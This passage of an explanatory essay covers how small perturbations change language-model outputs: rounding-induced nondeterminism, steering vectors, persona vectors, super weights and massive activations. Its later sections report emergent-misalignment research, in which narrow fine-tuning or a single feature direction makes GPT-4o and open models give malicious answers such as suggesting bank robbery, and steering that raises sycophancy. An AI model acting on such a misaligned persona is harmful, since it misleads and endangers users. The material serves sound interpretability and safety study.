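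Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.98. A perturbation that shifts the gap by 0.03 puts the second token ahead by 0.01, and greedy decoding outputs it instead. The alternative is to draw the token at random. The software then divides the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the leading token more strongly. If no other token has a real chance, the same shift has these effects:

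| Temperature | Probability of the first token before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.50% | 49.75% | 0.75 points |
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 47.5% | 7.5 points |
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 61 points |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Random sampling makes the threshold gradual. At temperature 1, two independent draws at this step would differ about half the time even without the perturbation. If both runs use the same random numbers, the perturbation changes the token in only 0.75 per cent of draws.

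Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a greedy choice to change. If token 1 is the leader, z is a logit before the perturbation and Δz is the change in it, then some other token v must satisfy

Δz_v − Δz_1 > z_1 − z_v

Raising every logit by 10 therefore has no effect, but changing the gap between two nearly tied top tokens by 0.03 can change the word. Switching number formats can unintentionally cause a shift of that size. In the small model TinyLlama-1.1B, switching between two 16-bit formats typically moved each logit by 0.026, which moves the gap between two logits by about 0.037 if the errors are independent.

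### How a difference survives identical words

When two runs produce the same token, they start the next position with the same vector, however much their activations differed at the previous position. The difference can return only through attention, which uses the altered activations from earlier positions. The software stores the numbers attention needs from those positions in the KV cache, so a difference can last through many identical words.

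Jaca and colleagues observed this in their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They made small random changes to the vectors of the prompt's tokens and generated text with greedy decoding. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the altered and unaltered runs first produced the same words, while the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Once the runs produced different tokens, the distance jumped to a ceiling within a short stretch of text. The other pairs followed less regular patterns.

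To test what carries the difference forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how many tokens attention could read. With a window of one token, each position reads only itself, and the texts never diverged. With a very small window, they diverged almost at once, because the altered tokens made up most of what the model could read. With an intermediate window, they never diverged. The researchers explain that the larger shared context kept the first few words the same, and then identical new tokens filled the window until the altered prompt dropped out of it. With a window large enough to include the prompt throughout, the texts diverged after a delay.

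The altered prompt can still affect the model indirectly after it leaves the window, because each layer can relay the difference one window further. In a model with 28 layers and a window of 16 tokens, the difference can travel up to 28 × 15 = 420 positions. If the words have stayed the same, no difference remains beyond that distance.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention is the carrier of chaotic growth. Their test shows that attention carries a difference from one position to another, but not that the difference grows, because it could flip a token after being carried without growing. Short windows also put the model in conditions unlike its training, so the delays may not match those in normal use.

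### Why one growth rate fits poorly

In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearly identical states grows on average as

d(t) = d₀ · exp(λt)

where t counts the steps and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Jaca and colleagues fitted this curve to the distance between runs, from the first generated token until the distance stopped rising. The fit was generally poor, since the distance changed little for a long time and then jumped. They therefore also recorded the number of tokens before the first different word, and found that it varied widely between pairs.

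Such a pattern doesn't require the hidden difference to grow. Suppose the difference stays the same size and is large enough to flip 1 per cent of token choices, those where the two leading logits are nearly tied. Each pair of texts will then be identical until the first flipped token, which will come within 10 tokens for about a tenth of pairs and within 69 for half. A tenth of pairs will still be identical after 229 tokens.

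Varying the size of the perturbation could distinguish the two explanations. If the difference grows exponentially, a perturbation ten times smaller delays the first different word by a fixed number of tokens, ln(10) / λ, where λ is the growth rate per token. If the difference stays constant, the smaller perturbation makes the average wait about ten times longer, because near-ties close enough for it to flip are about ten times rarer.

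Farid lists the growth rate over generated tokens as unmeasured and as an open problem. Horváth (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Models*, comes closer to a measurement. Horváth had nine language models write 1,000 tokens from each of 1,000 prompts, and compared hidden vectors, scaled to length 1, from pairs of runs that began with different prompts. The average distance fell at first and then hovered around a level above zero. Horváth described this with

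d_next ≈ λ · d + ε

In this formula, λ is the fraction of the distance that remains after each step, and ε is a constant added at each step. The distance settles at ε / (1 − λ). For Qwen2.5-3B at temperatures of 0.4 to 0.7, λ was 0.33 and ε was 0.47, which gives a distance of 0.70, or a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

Horváth also swapped two tokens in each prompt and calculated a growth rate for the resulting difference, after subtracting ε. Horváth warns that this rate isn't a rigorous Lyapunov exponent. The reported averages were negative for all six models in the main results, which is compatible with Jaca and colleagues' sudden separations. Two texts can have nothing in common and still stay at a steady distance. Horváth also recorded the hidden vectors only every ten tokens, so a jump at a single token would fall between readings.

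### Rounding errors that change the text

A perturbation can be accidental. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why a chatbot's replies can vary even with greedy decoding. A graphics chip repeats a model's calculation exactly if the inputs and the software are the same. But servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects how the chip splits up its sums, which can change how the results are rounded. Someone who sends the same prompt twice may get two different texts because the number of other people's requests in the batch changed.

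*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* describes the lab's test, in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts. All of them shared the same first 102 tokens. The lab then rewrote the relevant chip programs to add in the same order for every batch size. After that change, all 1,000 texts were the same, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adopting this method in SGLang, a program for serving language models.

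Hardware can also change the text a model produces. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied more for reasoning models, whose two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities. Using 32-bit numbers almost eliminated the variation.

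Du and colleagues isolated the effect of the number format by running the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16, two common 16-bit formats. Depending on the model and the task, 49 to 100 per cent of greedy outputs differed. On 100 school maths problems, 59 of TinyLlama-1.1B's outputs differed, and in 30 of those the two leading logits were exactly tied in BF16 at the point of divergence. In the outputs that agreed, the median gap between the two leading logits at a matched step was 5.9. The rounding errors accumulated in the layers were about the same size in both groups, so closeness to the threshold separated the groups much better than the size of the hidden difference.

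An experiment with more precise arithmetic supports this explanation. Du and colleagues recalculated the logits with 32-bit numbers only at the steps where the gap was below 0.001, about 1 per cent of the total. The share of identical outputs rose from 41 to 63 per cent. Recalculating at every step raised it slightly less, to 60 per cent, because it also altered choices that had been safe. Near-ties were only part of the cause, since the gap was above 0.001 in 29 of the 59 divergent outputs. Du and colleagues attribute those flips to differences that had accumulated in earlier layers.

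These accidental differences also complicate experiments on deliberate perturbations. If the altered run uses a different batch size from the unaltered one, the first word that differs may come from rounding rather than the perturbation.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Exponential growth is easier to measure if the model never has to choose. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop in which a model receives, in place of a chosen token, the average of all token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), weighted by the probabilities it has just computed. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the last, so the text doesn't grow. If x is the current input vector, p_i the probability of token i and e_i its embedding, the next input is

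F(x) = p₁·e₁ + p₂·e₂ + …

A small change in x then leads to a small change in the next input. For a model that uses the same embeddings at its input and its output, the Jacobian of one step is

DF = (C / T) · J

J is the Jacobian of the network, from the input vector to the last hidden vector, and T is the temperature. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, which measures how widely the likely tokens are spread. Jones calls C / T the readout factor. If only two tokens have any chance, with probabilities p and 1 − p, its gain is

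p · (1 − p) · |e₁ − e₂|² / T

This is greatest when the tokens are tied, and at p = 0.99 it is only a twenty-fifth as large. The readout factor is a smooth version of the greedy threshold. It is small at high temperatures because it is divided by T, and small at low temperatures, except near a tie, because one token has nearly all the probability and C almost vanishes. In four long scans without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, with stretches of repeating text within that range.

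Steering could also move the loop between repetition and chaos. In the most detailed tests, on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones added a vector that separates philosophical sentences from neutral ones, at 6 to 8 per cent of the residual stream's typical length. The loop either settled into a phrase such as "is it is it" or wandered without repeating, depending on the vector's exact strength and the temperature. The vector's meaning wasn't essential. In one comparison, three random vectors of the same length produced chaos at 8 to 13 per cent of settings, compared with 7 per cent for the philosophy vector.

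Jones found that the readout factor accounted for most of the growth that steering added. In a scan of more than 5,000 settings, the readout's relative gain per step was about 13 times as high in chaotic loops as in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature. The network's relative gain hardly differed between the two. More tokens were competing in the chaotic loops, so a small change in the logits could shift the average much further.

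The type of loop also determined whether rounding errors mattered. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice with 64-bit numbers, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. The two runs came to differ in their most probable token in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their Lyapunov exponents. At a growth rate of 0.3 per step, for example, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ takes 107 steps to reach 1 per cent. In periodic loops, the difference usually shrank. With BF16, however, nearly all runs separated within a step or two in both types of loop.

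Jones states that this loop differs from ordinary text generation. An ordinary model adds a definite token to a growing text, and if a hidden difference doesn't change which token the model chooses, that token carries none of the difference forward. Lyapunov exponents from the averaged loop therefore don't give the missing growth rate for ordinary text generation.

### Does a different word commit the model?

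Positive feedback keeps a frog oocyte mature after the hormone is gone, and text can reinforce itself too. Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts with greedy decoding, and 37 of each model's continuations ended in a repeating phrase. Each repetition made the next more likely. In GPT-2, the smallest gap within a cycle between the repeated token and the second most likely token rose from a median of 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth.

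At a temperature of 0.5, and counting only that competitor, the chance of leaving the loop at that token is 33 per cent with a gap of 0.36 and 0.07 per cent with a gap of 3.63. The gap then levels off at a median of about 4.2 in GPT-2, so self-reinforcement and saturation together hold the model in one state, as they do in the oocyte.

A loop is less permanent than the oocyte's state. Farid proves that if the logits in a loop settle to fixed values, random sampling will eventually break the loop at any temperature above zero, though this may take far more tokens than the text contains. When GPT-2 sampled freely for 200 tokens, 68 per cent of its texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27 per cent at 0.5 and none at 0.9 or above. At a temperature of 0.2, a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, kept rephrasing the same step instead of repeating itself exactly, and 13 of its 18 attempts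 at maths problems reached the length limit before finishing.

The model's state is stored mainly in the text. Farid raised the temperature whenever GPT-2 entered a loop, which cut the share of texts with exact loops from 68 to 6 per cent. But 94 per cent of the outputs were still repetitive because the earlier repetitions remained in the context. The oocyte's switch likewise became reversible only when researchers broke its feedback loop. The equivalent for a model would be to delete or replace the repeated words.

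Whether this counts as bistability depends on how the input is defined. If the input is all the text so far, an unperturbed model has no alternative states, because the same text gives the same probabilities apart from rounding. If the input is only the original prompt, a repeating continuation and a normal one can both be long-lived states. A past perturbation can also leave altered numbers in the KV cache. Clearing the cache and recomputing it from the text would show whether a lasting effect depends on those numbers or on the words.

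Jones's averaged loop meets the stricter definition because its prompt and window are fixed. At one setting of steering and temperature, it produced "is it is it" from one starting vector and repeated "The existence" from another. In the region Jones examined most closely, both families of loops existed at about a fifth of the settings.

An ordinary change of wording doesn't necessarily reinforce itself like this. Every word a model writes stays in its context, but only some words push the model further in the same direction. Writing "large" instead of "big", for example, changes the context without necessarily making "large" more likely next time.

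### Different wording and different conduct

Two texts can differ from the second sentence onwards and still reach the same answer. Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama-1.1B produced identical text in both number formats for 41 per cent of the maths problems, but the same final answer for 58 per cent. The gap was much larger for code. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs for only 26.2 per cent of the problems in a standard coding test, but its two programs either both passed or both failed for 97.6 per cent. The model solved about half the problems, so the high agreement wasn't just a result of failing everything.

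Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On 100 maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 right in one format and 28 in the other, but it got 19 problems right in only one of the two. Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 66 per cent correctly with its usual prompt format, had such reversals on 2 per cent of problems. This suggests that small differences change answers most often where a model is already unsure, though the models and prompts differed too.

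Jones's tests of complete answers support the same conclusion. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned in ordinary text with greedy decoding, it answered 89 per cent of 256 maths problems correctly, and a change of batch size altered 2.3 per cent of its answers. With a method that feeds back averaged embeddings, the change altered 21 per cent of answers, but only 22 to 30 per cent were correct. Averaging may not be the cause, because 17.6 per cent of answers still changed when that method fed back only the most probable token.

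In three reasoning models, 290 of the 293 changed answers came from problems where at least one run had reached its length limit. When both runs finished within the limit, only 3 of 957 comparisons gave different answers. A different chain of reasoning usually led to the same answer when the model had room to finish.

Answers to maths problems are only a small part of what people mean by a model's behaviour, which also includes whether the model refuses a request, tells the truth or takes a harmful action. A single token can change that behaviour, for instance when an agent chooses between a command that lists files and one that deletes them. But hundreds of tokens can change in a long explanation without affecting the model's behaviour in these respects.

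A single pair of diverging texts is therefore weak evidence that a perturbation has changed a model's conduct. A better test compares many runs with the perturbation to many without it, scoring each run for the conduct in question. If the model refuses a dangerous request in 90 per cent of runs in both sets, the perturbation has had no measurable effect on refusals, even if no two texts match. Small shifts take many runs to detect. A standard statistical test needs about 700 runs in each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 90 to 85 per cent.

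## Which small internal changes shift a model's behaviour?

A cell receptor responds to a few kinds of molecule and not to others that are far more abundant. Language models are similarly selective. A large random change to a model's activations may leave its behaviour unchanged, while a change of the same size in a particular direction can make the model flatter users or refuse requests more often.

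### Random, typical and feature directions

Heimersheim and Mendel's evidence that GPT-2 small is tuned to its own features came from moving one activation towards another. A real target changed the output sooner than an artificial one with matching statistics. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. A step of size t from the activation x towards a target y gives

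x + t · (y − x) = (1 − t) · x + t · y

so the step adds some of y but also removes some of x, and the removal has a strong effect of its own.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved x along the difference between two other activations, which avoids subtracting x itself. On about 2 million tokens, differences between real activations and differences between artificial ones now had almost the same average effect on the next-token probabilities. Both had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random from all 768 dimensions. Single features from sparse autoencoders also had more effect than these random directions, but only some had more than the typical differences. The features with the strongest effects came from autoencoders that describe each activation with few features.

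The corrected result supports a weaker claim than the original. GPT-2 small is more sensitive to the directions in which its activations normally vary than to other directions, but it may not be especially sensitive to individual features. A shift in next-token probabilities is also weak evidence of a change in behaviour, so researchers who want to change a particular behaviour start from texts that show it.

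### How to build a steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average over texts with the behaviour) − (average over texts without it)

Suppose the stream had only three dimensions, and flattering answers averaged (4, 1, 7) while plain answers averaged (2, 1, 8). The steering vector v would be the difference, (2, 0, −1). Whatever the two sets share cancels out, as the middle number does here. To steer the model, the researcher adds α · v to the stream while the model writes. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. If the two sets also differ in style or subject, the vector will include that difference.

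In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the procedure for character traits and named the results persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows the steps for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. The model answers each question under contrasting instructions, and a second model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. The average includes only pairs in which the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. The method averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer before subtracting.

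Later experiments found that such vectors are fairly durable and work for many traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from an early stage of OLMo-3-7B's training still steered the finished assistant. *PERSONA* (2026) reports trait scores that rose steadily with the strength of the vector, though traits the model already showed strongly, such as dependability, had little room to rise. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between a vector's length (the size of the difference between the two sets) and how well it steered.

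In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested whether the direction of a steering vector matters, using seven behaviours and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models chose between two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Steering moved the probability of that answer in the intended direction by an average of 12.4 percentage points across 109 settings of layer and strength, while random vectors of the same length moved it by 0.1 points. The average effect was also near zero for vectors built from the same texts with shuffled labels, and for random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did.

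Random vectors that raise a behaviour cancel out those that lower it, so an average effect near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Raj also found that the learned vector's effect exceeded the top of the range for its random controls at 72.5 per cent of settings. In Jones's feedback loop, however, random vectors produced chaos about as often as a meaningful vector did. A specific direction seems necessary to make a model more sycophantic but not to disrupt its output.

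### How strong is a steering vector?

The coefficient α means little by itself, because the residual stream has different lengths at different layers and in different models. Raj therefore reports the relative strength

η = |α · v| / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes a step further and scales the vector separately at each token, so that it always has the same share of that token's own length.

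*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of scale matters. In three layers of a model that handles images and text, the stream had an average length of 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral examples had lengths of 33 to 59. Adding the difference with α = 1 therefore changes the stream by about a seventh of its length. A vector as long as the stream would be about seven times as long as these differences. Steering vectors are thus small compared with the stream, but much larger than the noise of 1 per cent or less that Jing and colleagues used to study how changes grow.

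Steering vectors of equal relative strength can have different effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) scaled its vectors by the length of the stream, which was about 188 at layer 24 of a small model and 75 at layer 22. Although the push was the same share of the stream at both layers, it was 2.5 times as strong in absolute terms at layer 24, where the model's output became incoherent.

### Why behaviour follows an S-shaped curve

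In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how behaviour depends on steering strength. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make various statements, and recorded the probability of the answer that matched a given persona, such as a narcissist. They varied the steering strength m and the number N of example answers in the prompt. Learning from such examples without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

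Their formula applies to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the matching answer:

log-odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how quickly examples add evidence. (This α is an exponent, not a steering coefficient.) To get back to a probability, the standard conversion is

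p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

The paper's final formula agrees with the measurements, although one intermediate equation has a minus sign that conflicts with it. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured behaviour, averaged over five personas. The correlation was equally high for a 70-billion-parameter model.

The S shape comes from converting log-odds to a probability. Suppose there are no examples, the log-odds start at −4, and each unit of steering adds 2.

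| Steering strength | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 55 | 98% |

Each unit of steering adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the third unit raises the probability by 38 points and the first by only 10. The probability is X / (1 + X), where X is the odds. This is the ordinary saturating curve with a Hill coefficient of 1. It looks S-shaped when plotted against steering strength because each added unit multiplies the odds, here by 7.4, so the shape doesn't require any layer to amplify the change.

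Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a similar result for a simplified model in which a single matrix turns each context's vector into logits. The probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, even though the model has no chain of layers. They then tested 11 real language models with steering vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. A second model judged 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength. Most curves were S-shaped, with exceptions where steering made punctuation the most likely next token.

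An S-shaped behavioural curve is therefore not evidence of a cascade. A better test is to plot the log-odds against the steering strength. The plot would bend upwards if the layers after the injection added steepness of their own. Bigelow and colleagues' measurements fit a straight line over a moderate range, so those layers seem to pass the change on roughly in proportion. But their formula describes averages over many prompts, and averaging could hide sharp thresholds for individual prompts, as it did for the frog oocytes.

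The formula also explains how a small change can have a large effect when a model is near a tipping point. With b = −4, γ = 1 and an exponent of one half, nine examples bring the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 27 per cent. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds then raises the probability to 73 per cent. With no examples, the same steering raises the probability only from 2 to 12 per cent.

### Where the curve breaks down

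Steering stops working when it is too strong. For most of the personas, Bigelow and colleagues found the expected curve only for strengths between −3 and 3 or between −1.5 and 1.5. At much larger strengths, the probability drifted to 50 per cent, which is chance level. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, because of normalization, a strong enough steering vector makes the logits almost independent of the prompt.

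Before that point, the probability of most tokens in the simplified model rises up to some steering strength and then falls, as the few tokens that best fit the concept gain probability at their expense. Real models showed the same pattern. Steering also harms general performance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that, at small strengths, the model's average prediction error grows with the square of the steering strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the increase in error. The effect on log-odds only doubles, so weak steering is preferable where it is enough.

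Raj measured some of these side effects. At steering strengths chosen to keep losses on three standard tests below 3 percentage points, accuracy on a separate set of maths problems fell by 10 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The effects on multiple-choice answers didn't always carry over to free writing. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy in written answers was 2.29 without steering and either 1.35 or 2.77 with it, depending on the sign of the vector. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with either sign.

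### Small changes to the weights

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions per subject. When a model trained on incorrect car advice was asked for quick ways to earn money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, the one that controlled misalignment most strongly normally responds to toxic speech by morally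 questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar results in four open models, where steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many kinds of character from their original training text. Strengthening a malicious character is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

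Very small weight changes can be enough. Wang and colleagues describe work by Edward Turner and colleagues, who went down to a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. Such a change replaces a matrix W with W + u · wᵀ, where u and w are vectors, so the output for an input x becomes

W · x + (w · x) · u

A rank-one change to a matrix always pushes the output along the same direction u, by an amount that depends on the input. If that amount were the same for every input, this would be ordinary steering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also connects fine-tuning to steering in this way. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, a rank-one change is small in the sense that it has 19,000 adjustable numbers instead of 70 million, but it can still push the output strongly along u.

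Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing this direction from the activations made several of the models less misaligned. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that in two models with 32 billion parameters, the directions from fine-tuning on code had low or negative similarity to those from fine-tuning on advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

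Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice also share some of the components involved in misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers.

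| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, and all three copies had the same starting model, so other models may use different heads.

Misalignment can also be easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first saw an even stronger effect. After a little good training, Qwen2.5-14B seemed to resist becoming misaligned again. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They conclude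 that both misalignment and its reversal depend heavily on superficial features of the training data.

These fine-tuning results all concern lasting changes to weights. The altered matrix acts on every token of every conversation, whereas a passing change in activations happens once. The closest counterpart in the rod cell would be a mutation in rhodopsin, not the arrival of a photon. The steering experiments are closer to a passing change because they leave the weights unchanged, but they too keep adding the vector throughout the text. Together, the two kinds of experiment show that a sustained push along one direction can broadly change a model's behaviour, but they don't show that a brief push would. To find out, researchers could add the vector for a few tokens, stop, and compare the rest of the text over many runs.

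### Single weights and massive activations

Some weights matter far more than others. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling less than 0.001 per cent of the weights in BERT, an early transformer, badly damaged its predictions. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an even more extreme case in LLaMA2-13B. Resetting one normalization parameter to its initial value raised the model's perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. This model's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so its predictions were worse than random guessing. Changing parameters at two other positions in the same vector made no noticeable difference.

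In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues gave the name "super weights" to a few individual weights whose removal ruins a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It did not show that every modern model has them. A large weight isn't necessarily a super weight, so searching for a model's largest weights is not a reliable way to find one.

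Super weights are linked to massive activations, a few entries in the residual stream that are often thousands of times larger than usual. These activations appear at only a few tokens, typically the first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through several models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP block adds the huge values to the stream, where they stay until an MLP block near the end cancels them by adding their negatives.

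The MLP blocks in these models compute two sets of numbers from the same input and multiply them together, which can make the output grow as the square of the input. Sun and colleagues' analysis gives, for an affected entry,

output ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

where d is the number of dimensions, θ is the angle between the block's input and one special direction, and λ is a constant set by the weights. For an input in a random direction, d · cos²θ averages 1. For an input exactly along the special direction it is d, which is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. The same block can therefore give an ordinary output for one token and an output thousands of times larger for another. Normalization sets the ceiling, since it fixes the length of the input.

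In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the special direction is close to a single entry of the input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this was entry 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token, where the output reached about 400, and about 1 or less in size at the other tokens. They also generated random inputs and moved the largest value to different positions. Massive activations appeared when it was at position 894 but not at either of the two other positions they show. They dispute one of Sun and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, which held approximately in only one of the six models Mao and colleagues examined. In both analyses, the output still grows as the square of the input, which is a response coefficient of 2, the same as for double phosphorylation when the signal is weak.

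This is the clearest case so far of a single step in a language model with very high gain. But massive activations are nearly the same for every prompt, so they don't carry a message as a rod's cascade does. They resemble the rod's steady dark current more than its response to light. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a substitute for fixed parameters that the model's design lacks. Disrupting them tends to damage the model's use of language generally, and nothing here suggests that it would give the model a new motive or character.

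One effect of massive activations is to make later attention blocks put a lot of weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that weakening these sinks moderately improved performance, while removing them completely made it worse. Sun and colleagues could suppress either massive activations or sinks without loss of performance by changing the model's design or training.

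Massive activations can also distort the measure of steering strength. Suppose 99 tokens have streams of length 50 and the first token has one of length 5,000. The average length is 99.5, so a steering vector of length 10 seems to have a relative strength of about 10 per cent, when it is 20 per cent for every token except the first.

### Interference between unrelated features

Pathways in a cell can affect one another when they share a component, which biologists call crosstalk. In yeast, the responses to pheromone and to high salt use some of the same kinases, so a signal in one pathway can leak into the other unless the cell keeps them apart. Superposition creates a similar problem in language models. If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, adding a vector of length 30 along one also adds 3 along the other.

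In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) mapped pairs of features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small that interfere despite having unrelated meanings, then measured how changing one feature affected the next-token probabilities. In an example on their poster, they steer along a "Beethoven" feature while the model completes a sentence about someone trying a new recipe. Patterns of interference shared by the two small models also predicted shifts in much larger models from the Llama and Gemma families, so interference is not just random noise that differs between models.

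The angle between two steering vectors gives only a rough idea of how steering one behaviour will affect another. Raj steered each of seven behaviours at a relative strength of 0.2, at seven depths in each model, and measured the effect on the other six. Vectors that pointed in similar directions tended to push behaviours the same way, but the correlation was only 0.29. The absolute cosine similarity had almost no relation to the size of the side effect. An engineer who adds a vector to reduce sycophancy therefore has to measure what happens to refusals and other behaviours.

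## How can a behavioural shift be traced back to the change that started it?

Biologists map a pathway by blocking one step, or forcing it to stay active, and seeing what changes. Suppose a hormone switches on two proteins, A and B. If B stays inactive when A is blocked, B depends on A. If a permanently active form of B produces the cell's usual response while A is still blocked, B acts after A. The cycloheximide experiment on frog oocytes used this approach by stopping the cell from making Mos while leaving the existing kinases working.

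Such experiments show the order of the steps but not which links are direct, because a change in one protein soon spreads through the network to distant proteins as well as its immediate targets. With feedback, upstream proteins respond too.

### Recovering direct links from system-wide responses

In 2002, Boris Kholodenko and colleagues published modular response analysis (MRA), a method for separating direct links from indirect ones. A biologist perturbs each step in turn, waits for the cell to settle, and measures the percentage change in every step. From these measurements, the biologist calculates each link's local response coefficient, which is the response coefficient the link would have if nothing else in the network changed.

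Suppose X activates Y with a coefficient of 2, Y activates Z with a coefficient of 2, and Z inhibits X with a coefficient of −0.25. The biologist doesn't know these relationships, but has three drugs, each of which would raise one protein by 1 per cent if the other two proteins didn't respond. The measurements are as follows.

| Drug acts on | Change in X | Change in Y | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
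| X | +0.50% | +1.00% | +2.00% |
| Y | −0.25% | +0.50% | +1.00% |
| Z | −0.125% | −0.25% | +0.50% |

Every protein responds to every drug, although the network has only three links. To find what acts directly on Z, the biologist uses the two experiments in which the drug acted on something else. If a is the direct effect of X on Z and b is that of Y,

2.00 = 0.50 · a + 1.00 · b

1.00 = −0.25 · a + 0.50 · b

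The solution is a = 0 and b = 2, so X affects Z only through Y. The same calculation for X and Y recovers the other two links. The biologist doesn't need to know how strong the drugs are, because a stronger drug multiplies both sides of an equation by the same factor.

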